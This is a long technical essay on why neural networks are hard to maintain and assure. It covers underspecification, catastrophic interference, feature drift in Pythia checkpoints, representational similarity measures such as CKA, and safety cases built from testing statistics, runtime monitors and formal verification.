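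D'Amour and colleagues measured differences in behaviour and did not trace them to particular units. Their models are also old and small by current standards. Even then, using a larger model did not clearly solve the problem. Thirty copies of a larger classifier that scored 86.2% on ordinary images varied more than copies of ResNet-50 when the contrast changed, although the 30 shared most of their training. The practical danger for a maintainer is replacing a model with a retrained one because it scores the same on the usual test. She can reduce this danger by testing for the specific behaviour she needs, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, if she can think of it in advance.

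### Teaching a network one more fact

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave a classic demonstration in philosophy of how widely a network spreads its knowledge. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They then trained a second network on the same statements plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

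In a conventional semantic network, which stores facts as labelled links between concepts, the new fact would appear as an extra part. Ramsey and colleagues found that the differences between their two networks' weights were "many and widespread", and that nobody could point to the one that encoded the fact about fish eggs. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its knowledge of one statement when it judged another, because every weight carries information about many statements. They were challenging the common-sense view that people have separate beliefs which can act separately. An engineer who wants to find and delete one false statement faces the same difficulty.

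The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because Ramsey and colleagues trained the second network separately instead of training the first one further. Unless both runs began from the same random weights, some of the differences would have appeared even without the new statement, and the four hidden units could have ended up in any of 24 orders. Training another network on the original 16 statements would have shown how much of the difference came from adding the statement about fish eggs.

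Ramsey and colleagues' claim that no part stands for any one statement doesn't depend on this comparison. They conceded that a network might have a hidden order, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence and nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues saw no reason to expect a similar order in a network. Spreading knowledge over shared weights also has a benefit, because the first network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not among its 16 statements.

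Critics of Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that Henry can learn that the car keys are in the refrigerator by being told, whereas a network like theirs needs massive retraining to learn one new fact. Training the existing network on the new fact alone takes less computation, but it can destroy old knowledge. As an example, the earlier model of bearing wear has one weight on load and one on speed, and both start at zero.

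1. Engineers train it on a bearing with a load of 1, a speed of 1 and a wear of 2. Both weights rise to 1, and the estimate is correct.
2. They then train it only on a stationary bearing, with a load of 1, a speed of 0 and no wear. The weight on load falls to 0. The weight on speed stays at 1, because an input of zero gives training no reason to change it.
3. The model is now right about the stationary bearing, but it estimates the wear on the first one as 1, which is half the correct value.

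The model could have fit both bearings with a weight of 0 on load and 2 on speed. Training missed this solution because the second stage included no data on the first bearing. If engineers alternate training between the two bearings, the remaining error on the first halves with each round.

McCloskey and Cohen studied this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. They taught a network to add one to other numbers, then trained it only on adding two, and it lost its earlier answers. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but a maintainer must then keep the old data, train on it again, and know which old abilities need protecting.

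### Watching features change in language models

Researchers can now follow features as a language model learns by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied three open models with about a billion weights each. They used a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations at several checkpoints as sums of a few directions from one shared dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and it keeps the same number across checkpoints even if its direction changes. Sharing a dictionary avoids matching separate ones, which is error-prone because dictionaries trained from different seeds contain partly different features.

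Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know which features help a model choose the right verb form, as in "the keys are" and not "the keys is". They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop if they set a feature to zero, and called this its indirect effect, IE. They then divided each feature's effect among the checkpoints:

$$\text{share at checkpoint } c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_k |\mathrm{IE}_k|}$$

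The shares below are for four features of the model Pythia-1B after it had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "Man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

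The feature for "man" mattered early, hardly mattered at the second checkpoint and mattered again at the end. An engineer who had examined only the second checkpoint might have dismissed it as irrelevant to verbs. The shares don't measure the size of any effect, and the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, based on the text that activated each feature most. Still, the shares show that a feature's importance for a task can change a lot during training.

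He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that the apparent meaning of an activation pattern can change even when the pattern itself doesn't. They examined the readout, the final set of weights in a language model, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The score for token $v$ is $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $w_v$ is that token's row of weights. If these become $h'$ and $w'_v$ at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

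$$(h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

so it can change through the second term alone, while the hidden state stays exactly the same. He and colleagues gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". With the readout from that checkpoint, the hidden state favoured "is". When they kept the hidden state and substituted the readout from the end of training, it favoured "are".

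In the Pythia models that He and colleagues studied, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By then, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden states) could already classify the subject as singular or plural, although the model's own answers did not yet show the distinction. In small models that differed only in how fast the readout was set to learn, a faster readout developed earlier and closed the gap between the probe and the model's answers sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Each of these small models was trained only once.

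Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, asked when a network in training starts to represent a pattern, given that its activations change gradually. The Pythia results suggest that the answer can depend on whether one checks a probe or the network's output. A maintainer who labels a hidden state by the output it produces is therefore partly describing the weights applied after it.

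Both sets of measurements follow models through their original training, when the largest changes happen. They don't show how much features change when engineers briefly fine-tune a finished model, which is the more common maintenance job. There is some evidence that change continues late in training. In OLMo-1B, another model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, accuracy on verb forms mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion, which someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed.

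### The same input in a different state

Some networks respond differently to the same input even when their weights haven't changed. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, so its next state depends on both its previous state and the new input. For example, a unit's activation might be half its previous activation plus the new input. An input of 1 would then produce an activation of 1 if the previous activation was 0, but an activation of 2 if the previous activation was 2. We therefore can't tell what an activation of 1 stands for without knowing what came before it.

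The neuroscientist von Stein, in *Does the Brain Represent the World?* (1999), raised this problem for brains, whose cells have many feedback connections. If a brain's state depends on its history, no fixed state can stand for a given object. She had earlier proposed that the brain returns to a reference state before each input, so that the same input always leads to the same result. She later considered this only a partial solution, because it works only when the brain expects an input. Her more radical answer was to stop treating representation as a mapping from objects to internal states and to look for stability in the interaction between an organism and its surroundings.

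Engineers can reset an artificial network at any time, but this may remove an ability they want. Stich describes a recurrent network by Jeffrey Elman that reads a series of words and predicts the next one. Its state includes the context, so every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation. Resetting the network before every word would give a word the same representation each time it occurs, but the network could no longer use the earlier words. Resetting it between unrelated texts would be harmless.

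A transformer has no recurrent state, but attention makes the activations for each word depend on the text before it. An engineer who has saved the whole input can usually recover the same activations by running it again. For a recurrent network that has been running for days, she also needs a copy of its state.

### What each mechanism makes difficult

These mechanisms get in the way of different maintenance tasks, and some stop operating once a team deploys a network and freezes its weights.

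| Mechanism | Maintenance task it hinders most | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Changing one part, because an edit to a unit affects every feature that shares it | Remains |
| Reordering of units | Handing over notes on individual units after retraining | Stops |
| Underspecification | Replacing a model with a retrained one that has the same test score | No new differences arise, but untested behaviour may still be bad |
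| Catastrophic interference | Adding knowledge without causing regressions | Stops |
| Feature drift | Keeping labels and monitors accurate through further training | Stops |
| Dependence on earlier states | Reproducing a fault in order to locate it | Remains |

A frozen network is in one respect easier to maintain than XCON, whose rules kept changing. Engineers can study the same weights for as long as they like, and a correct description of what a direction does on a given input stays correct. Units are still shared and their roles still vary by context, but this makes the network hard to read more than it makes it unstable. Freezing also preserves every fault in the weights. To correct one, engineers must either change the weights and then recheck their descriptions, or work around the fault in the surrounding software.

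## The reply that structure stays stable while units change

Reordering the units of a layer changes what each unit stands for, but it doesn't change which inputs produce similar activations. If "cat" and "dog" produced similar patterns before the reordering, they still do afterwards. Defenders of connectionism have therefore replied to critics that stability lies in the pattern of similarities among a network's activations, not in the individual units. The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning on this idea, in which two things have similar meanings for a network if their activation vectors lie close together.

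### Training first and explaining afterwards

A programmer writing a conventional program to pronounce English would probably start with a theory of the task, such as a list of spelling rules, and then write code that applies it. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, called this kind of theory a competence model and noted that classical cognitive science expects the actual processing to depend on knowledge of it. Connectionists instead train a network first, then analyse it to find out how it solves the problem. Clark called this reversal explanatory inversion.

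A description of a network's structure made after training can be useful to a maintainer, but she has to check it against the network and redo it whenever the network changes. It is much more useful if most of it still holds after retraining.

The classic example is NETtalk, the pronunciation network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg introduced in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It took in seven letters at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with about 18,000 weights between them.

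Sejnowski and Rosenberg used cluster analysis to see what NETtalk's hidden units had learned. This procedure joins the two closest activation patterns into a group, then keeps joining the closest patterns or groups until all of them form a single tree. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) describes NETtalk's tree as placing hard "c" and "k" sounds together and separating vowels from consonants at the highest branches. Networks trained from different starting weights reportedly gave similar groupings.

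Elman later found comparable trees in his word-prediction network, this time with categories of grammar and meaning. Clark suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the nearest thing connectionists had to a classical competence theory.

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, concluded that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly reveal the statistics of the training data rather than properties of the networks. He cited Finch and Chater, who had collected text from electronic discussion groups and counted which words tended to occur near which others, within a window of five words. When they clustered words with similar counts, they got groups much like Elman's, and in some cases better ones, without training a network. Thornton accepted that Finch and Chater had studied only language, and that their results bore directly on only one type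 of network.

This is more of a problem for a psychologist than for a maintainer. If the similarities come from the data, that would explain why networks with different weights share them, and an engineer who retrains on the same data can expect to get them back. But a sensible-looking tree would then be weak evidence about how a particular network works. A copy of NETtalk could have a sensible tree and still mispronounce "yacht" because of a fault in the weights after the hidden layer.

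### Comparing networks without matching their units

Laakso and Cottrell knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are, so people had to compare them by eye. In their 1992 book *Holism*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a deeper problem by asking when two networks have the same activation space. They argued that the spaces can be the same only if their dimensions are. But to decide whether two dimensions are the same, we have to know whether they mean the same thing, and Churchland's theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

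Laakso and Cottrell replied that nobody needs to match the dimensions. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same $m$ inputs and record the hidden activations.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activation patterns, which gives $m(m-1)/2$ distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The networks can have different numbers of units, and rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change the result. Neuroscientists had a similar difficulty, since it is hard to match the units of a model to recorded cells, and they use a closely related method. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) presented that method as a way to relate models to brain measurements.

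Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the measured light as decimals ("real"), as binary digits, and as smooth bumps ("gaussian"). A fourth encoding, "sequential", gave only a sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so position gave information about colour.

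| Networks compared | Correlation between hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian encodings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Real encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | About 0.3 |

The agreement between the first three encodings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the encodings were already alike. Distances between inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the real and gaussian encodings, and at about 0.6 between binary and either of them. The agreement between networks of different sizes is stronger evidence, and it partly answers Thornton because the hidden layers were not copies of their inputs. With the real encoding, the correlation between input distances and hidden distances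 averaged only 0.23. However, all the networks had to learn the same five labels, which are also part of the training data, and any network that separates reds from blues has to move them apart somewhere.

The last row should worry an engineer most, because it shows that networks can do the same job without having the same structure. Both groups of networks had learned the same colour categories, yet their internal structures had little in common. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was probably because they had trained the networks for less time than in the first experiment.

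These networks also all learned from the same colour samples. Fodor and Lepore had asked Churchland to explain what happens when two individuals have quite different histories, which they called the collateral information problem. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* recounts that Churchland drew on Laakso and Cottrell's technique in this debate. But the colour experiments don't test the harder case of networks trained on different data. That case is also the usual one in maintenance, since engineers often retrain a network because they have new data.

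Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, made a further objection to any theory that relies on similarity of meaning. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one. A correlation over thousands of distances has the same weakness. Two networks for sorting berries could score 0.93 even if only one separates a poisonous species from an edible one. An engineer can reduce the risk by choosing which inputs to compare, such as only the berries that people confuse.

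They also noted that similarity of meaning probably doesn't carry over from one step to the next, and this applies to a series of updates. If the correlation between versions 1 and 2 is 0.9, and between versions 2 and 3 is also 0.9, the correlation between versions 1 and 3 can be as low as

$$0.9^2 - (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.62$$

An engineer who compares each version only with the previous one could miss a large change that builds up slowly. She should also compare each one with a fixed reference version.

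### Centred kernel alignment

For larger networks, researchers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its linear version compares dot products instead of distances. Let $X$ be a table of activations with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $X_c$ be the same table after subtracting each unit's average. The matrix $K = X_c X_c^\top$ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows, so $K_{ij}$ is large when inputs $i$ and $j$ produce similar activations. If $L$ is the corresponding matrix for the second network,

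$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the two matrices are the same up to scale. Here are three invented networks with two units each, after subtracting the averages.

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Car | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (1, −1) |

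In network 1, the dot products of cat, dog and car with themselves are 2, 2 and 4. The dot product of cat and dog is 0, and that of each animal with car is −2. The squares of all nine entries of $K$ add up to 4 + 4 + 16 + 2 × (0 + 4 + 4) = 40, with the factor of 2 because each pair appears twice.

Network 2 is network 1 rotated by 90 degrees. Every activation is different, but all the dot products are the same, so CKA is 40/40 = 1. This holds for any rotation $Q$, because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix:

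$$(X_c Q)(X_c Q)^\top = X_c Q Q^\top X_c^\top = X_c X_c^\top$$

Reordering the units leaves the score unchanged for the same reason.

Network 3 puts the dog closer to the car than to the cat. The dot product of the cat with itself is 4, and those of the dog and the car with themselves are 2 each. The dot product of the cat with either of the others is −2, and that of the dog with the car is 0. The numerator is now 8 + 4 + 8 + 2 × 4 = 28, and CKA is 28/40 = 0.7.

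The network that groups dogs with cars scores 0.7, but that is the lowest score we can get by shuffling the rows of network 1 and comparing the result with the original. Two of the six possible orders score 1 and the other four score 0.7, so the average is 0.8. The problem is extreme with only three inputs, but raw scores from large networks are also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give.

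Networks can also have a high CKA and behave differently. Suppose the next layer in network 1 labels an input "animal" if unit 1 is positive, which is correct for all three inputs. If network 2 has the same next layer, it fails to label the cat "animal", even though CKA is 1, because that layer's weights don't account for the rotation.

CKA can also miss small activations that have a large effect on the next layer. If network 1 gains a third unit with an activation of 0.1 for the cat, −0.1 for the dog and 0 for the car, CKA between the old and new versions is above 0.9999. But if the next layer multiplies the new unit's activation by 100, the unit adds 10 to the output for the cat and subtracts 10 for the dog, which may well reverse a decision. In a related warning about representational similarity analysis, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings about whether deep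 networks resemble primate visual systems could arise because researchers draw incorrect conclusions about mechanisms.

### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Engineers take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, freeze both, and train a small layer to connect them. They measure how much accuracy the combined network loses on inputs it hasn't seen. If it loses very little, the late layers can use the early layers' output, at least after the connecting layer converts it.

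The new layer that connects network 2 to the late layers of network 1 only has to undo the rotation. Its first output is unit 2's activation, and its second is unit 1's activation with the sign flipped. This turns the cat's (−1, 1) into (1, 1), and it also gives the correct numbers for the other two inputs.

Network 3 is more surprising. If its activations are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the connecting layer can calculate

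$$(-0.5u_1 + 1.5u_2,\; -0.5u_1 - 0.5u_2)$$

which reproduces network 1's activations exactly. So the stitching test succeeds for a pair of networks whose CKA is as low as it could be by shuffling. This is easy with three inputs and would be much harder with thousands, but it illustrates a general difference. Stitching measures whether the information is there in a form that a simple layer can convert, whereas CKA measures whether it already has a similar arrangement.

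Stitching is closer to what maintainers do, because it resembles replacing a component and fitting an adapter. But the adapter is itself trained, and if it is too powerful, it may perform some of the computation that engineers would attribute to the early layers.

### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much bolder claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and the other from text. If this is true, a maintainer could expect the main similarities between representations to remain after a change of architecture as well as a change of seed.

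The evidence came from comparing how vision models arrange a set of images with how language models arrange the captions. More capable language models produced arrangements more similar to those of the vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that larger networks can score higher on this comparison by chance.

The first is width. The numerator of CKA equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in $X_c^\top Y_c$, which compares every unit of one network with every unit of the other. Even if the networks are unrelated, chance correlations make these entries differ from zero, and squaring stops them from cancelling out. For $n$ inputs and two networks with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent, standardised units, the squared covariances add up on average to

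$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

After dividing by the denominator of CKA, the chance score still grows roughly in proportion to the number of units per input.

The second reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 144.

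Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and found the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the results exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s - c}{1 - c}\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 0.17 if the threshold is 0.4. In the cat, dog and car example, a third of the shuffles score 1, so the threshold would be 1 and no result could count as better than chance.

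They then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Besides CKA, they used a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the ten inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. Chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the networks are. The table shows how closely each measure followed the capability of the language model.

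| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one set of points fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The case against global convergence is weaker than the case for shared neighbours, because a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. The correlations also describe a trend, and don't show that the neighbour lists of any two models largely agree.

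*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on how similar they are, whereas the neighbour measure covers only close pairs and depends only on which inputs are among the nearest neighbours.

They therefore built a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. It uses each network's minimum spanning tree, which connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs, with the shortest possible total length of links. For $n$ inputs the tree has $n-1$ links, and the measure is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. This share generally rose with capability even after the correction for chance, so the agreement does seem to extend beyond small neighbourhoods. The two measures overlap, however,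 because the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour.

You and colleagues also checked whether the networks agreed on the length of each shared link. They gave a link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log d_1 - \log d_2\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. As $\tau$ fell, agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened, for close neighbours and for the whole tree. But the test becomes very strict very quickly. If two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1 and about 0.00007 when $\tau$ is 0.01, which was only their moderate setting. Their results show that capable models don't converge on nearly exact distances, which few engineers would need.

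Laakso and Cottrell defined sameness of content by distances, the part of the structure that seems to agree least between large models. Their results are fairly safe from the width problem, because they had 627 samples and at most ten hidden units. But their findings from small networks with a shared task may not hold for large models trained on different kinds of data.

### Comparing versions and repairing parts

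An engineer can use these methods without believing that all capable models converge. Before replacing a model with a retrained one, she can run the same few thousand inputs through both and list the inputs whose nearest neighbours changed most, which are good cases to test first. She should correct the scores for chance, especially if the new model is larger, and include unusual inputs such as the pixelated images that D'Amour and colleagues used.

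Knowing that a network's structure is stable may not help someone find a faulty part. *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation* (van Gelder, 1991) compares two ways of explaining a car engine. One describes the parts and how they interact. The other describes how quantities such as temperature and revolutions per minute change together. Van Gelder thought the second approach suited neural networks, whose behaviour can be explained as movement through a space of possible activations. But he observed that these quantities are not parts, so a mechanic cannot remove the r.p.m. as she could the carburettor.

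Similarity structure is a measure of the whole system's behaviour, like an engine's r.p.m., rather than a part that an engineer can adjust, like a carburettor. Suppose NETtalk pronounces the "c" in "cello" like an "s". A cluster analysis might show that its activation pattern is grouped with those for the "c" in "cell" and "city", which would be a good description of the fault. The engineer would want to move only that pattern, but the cluster tree doesn't show which of the 18,000 weights to change. She could retrain the network on "cello" and repeat the analysis to see what else had moved, but this would help her detect side effects only after retraining had caused them.

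Comparing layers can narrow the search a little. If two versions agree up to the fifth layer and differ after it, the sixth is a reasonable place to start. Searching within that layer still requires a unit that is smaller than the whole pattern but recurs from one training run to the next. One candidate is a subspace spanned by several features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.

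## The reply that engineers can assure behaviour without reading the internals

Another reply to the critics is that, if what matters is how a network behaves, engineers can specify that behaviour, test it, limit the conditions in which the network operates, surround it with checks and control how it changes. They can tell that NETtalk has a fault when it mispronounces "cello", before they look at any cluster tree. They don't have to say what unit 12 does, or care whether unit 57 takes over its job after retraining.

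Engineers already rely on many ordinary parts without inspecting their internals. Plant operators who buy a sealed pump rely on its rated pressure, fit a relief valve in case it fails, and test a replacement before switching over. But a pump that works at 10 and 20 bar will almost certainly work at 15, whereas a neural network that handles two similar inputs correctly may still fail on one between them. Engineers therefore need more evidence to assure a network's behaviour this way than a pump's.

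Paven (1996) made an early case for this reply in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis for Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment. He argued that assessors can validate a network because it only looks like a black box at first sight, and he tried out draft guidelines on two case studies. He left out recurrent networks because he considered the problems they raised notoriously difficult.

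### What a safety argument has to show

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly's *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* set out four criteria that such a case would have to show a network meets. The examples in the table apply these criteria to the bearing network.

| Criterion | What the network must do | Example |
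|---|---|---|
| G2 | Compute the desired function, or a safe part of it | Estimate wear correctly at normal loads and speeds |
| G3 | Behave predictably, and keep its correct answers while it learns | Still estimate 2.5 for the second bearing after training on the first |
| G4 | Tolerate faulty inputs (optional in some applications) | Detect a negative load reading and ignore it |
| G5 | Produce no hazardous outputs, whatever the input | Never report an estimate outside the permitted range |

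Kurd and Kelly used "behaviour" to mean the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the weights. G3 therefore allows an update to change every weight, as long as correct answers stay correct. The bearing network failed G3 when one correction moved a correct estimate from 2.5 to 2.83.

Kurd and Kelly observed that safety-critical systems used neural networks only as advisers, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a larger role. Most research had instead tried to raise average performance. A safety assessor wants to know what a network does when it is wrong, even if it is right 99% of the time and greatly improves on its predecessor.

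### How much a clean test record proves

The closest thing a network has to a specification written as rules is a description of the conditions it must handle, together with data that represent them. For the bearing network, engineers might require measurements at every combination of low, medium and high load and speed, and have a second team check the measured wear.

Engineers also set some data aside for testing. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean. In the process it describes, developers keep the test data out of training and model selection, then use it to evaluate the one model they chose.

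Suppose the chosen network fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it will meet. Its chance of passing $n$ independent random tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 3,000 tests without a failure supports the claim that the network's failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the network fails once, the team needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim.

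The formula assumes the tests are independent, and they often aren't. A team might test an aircraft's vision system on 3,000 video frames from ten flights. If the frames from one flight all succeed or all fail together, the team has effectively run ten tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

Choosing among models after seeing the test results also invalidates the bound. If 20 candidate networks each fail on 0.12% of inputs, each has about a 3% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If their results are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least one passes. The team would then claim that this network fails on at most 0.1% of inputs, when it actually fails on 0.12%.

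Even a correct bound on the failure rate applies only to the average over inputs. A network that always fails in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. Engineers can test that situation separately if they think of it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists the lack of a specification of expected behaviour among the limits of testing.

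For very dangerous failures, the number of tests needed is impractically large. Aviation rules conventionally allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one about once in ten million, and a major one about once in 100,000. The same formula gives the failure-free testing time needed for each target.

| Target failure rate | Testing time, one copy | Testing time, 1,000 copies at once |
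|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. Its developers get some of the assurance that tests can't provide by analysing the design, for instance by reviewing every line of code that can command the brakes. Kurd and Kelly held that a safety case for a highly critical use needs arguments from analysis as well as from tests. Without a readable design, developers of neural networks have to get most of that extra assurance elsewhere.

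### Operating limits, monitors and spare networks

One way to get this assurance is to limit the conditions under which the network must work. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers of a machine learning component for aircraft must define its operational design domain, the conditions under which it has to work as expected. This definition also guides which data they collect. If the bearing network's domain is loads and speeds from 0 to 2, its developers need data from that whole range but not from outside it.

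The system must then detect when the network is operating outside its domain. Cima and colleagues hold that any guarantee about new data requires a check that inputs match the expected distribution. This is fairly easy with two sensors, although checking each reading separately would accept a load of 2 with a speed of 0 even if that pair never appeared in the data. It is much harder with a camera, because every pixel can be within its normal range while the picture as a whole is unlike anything in training.

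A runtime monitor checks each input or output while the system runs and switches to a fallback if something looks wrong. For the bearing network, the fallback might be to send a mechanic. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on 1,000 of every million inputs. A monitor that catches 99% of these errors misses ten. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of the good outputs, it raises 9,990 false alarms along with the 990 correct ones.

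Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. Sending a mechanic to a healthy bearing wastes an hour, but handing control of an aircraft to a surprised pilot can itself be dangerous. Adelard points out that operators may have to diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge, which is demanding. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) likewise says that placing a human in the loop is not enough.

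Simple monitors also miss plausible errors. When the bearing network estimated 1.5 and the measured wear was 2, no range check would have objected. A monitor has to know something the network doesn't, perhaps from a vibration sensor. (It could also read the network's activations with a probe, but then the internals matter again.)

Engineers can get a second opinion from another network. If two networks each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both fail together on only 0.01%. Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to be that independent. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, copies of an image classifier were wrong on about 24% of ordinary images, and any two copies gave different answers on 16%. If the copies' errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of the images. But whenever exactly one copy is wrong, the two disagree, so that can happen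 on at most 16% of images. Both must therefore be wrong on at least

$$\frac{24.1\% + 24.1\% - 16\%}{2} \approx 16\%$$

of the images, nearly three times as many as independence would give.

Those copies differed only in their seed. Networks with different designs and training data should share fewer errors, though probably still some. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that even 27 versions of a conventional program, written separately by different programmers, failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Redundancy helps, but engineers have to measure how much by counting joint failures, which again takes a very large number of tests when failures are rare.

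### Proving a limit on the output

Tests check a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a region. The original bearing network is small enough to prove a limit on its output by hand. If load and speed are each between 1 and 2, unit A, which averages them, also outputs between 1 and 2. Unit B's sum, load minus speed, is then between −1 and 1, so B outputs between 0 and 1. The estimate is A plus B, so it cannot exceed 3 for any input in this range.

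This bound is quick to calculate but loose, because A reaches 2 only when both readings are 2, and B is then zero. To get the exact maximum, we can treat B's two states separately:

$$\text{B positive: } 1.5 \times \text{load} - 0.5 \times \text{speed} \le 2.5$$

$$\text{B zero: } 0.5 \times \text{load} + 0.5 \times \text{speed} \le 2$$

The true maximum is 2.5, at a load of 2 and a speed of 1. The proof uses every weight but doesn't require knowing what A or B stands for.

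Running the proof again after an update is also useful. The training step that corrected the first bearing raised the estimate at a load of 2 and a speed of 1 to 2.83. If engineers had set a limit of 2.5, the new proof attempt would have revealed the violation even if nobody had kept that load and speed as a test case.

Verification is difficult because each unit whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases to check. With 300 such units, there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verification tools avoid checking most of them individually by using quick bounds to rule out whole groups at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 hidden units from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, has since included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million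 weights.

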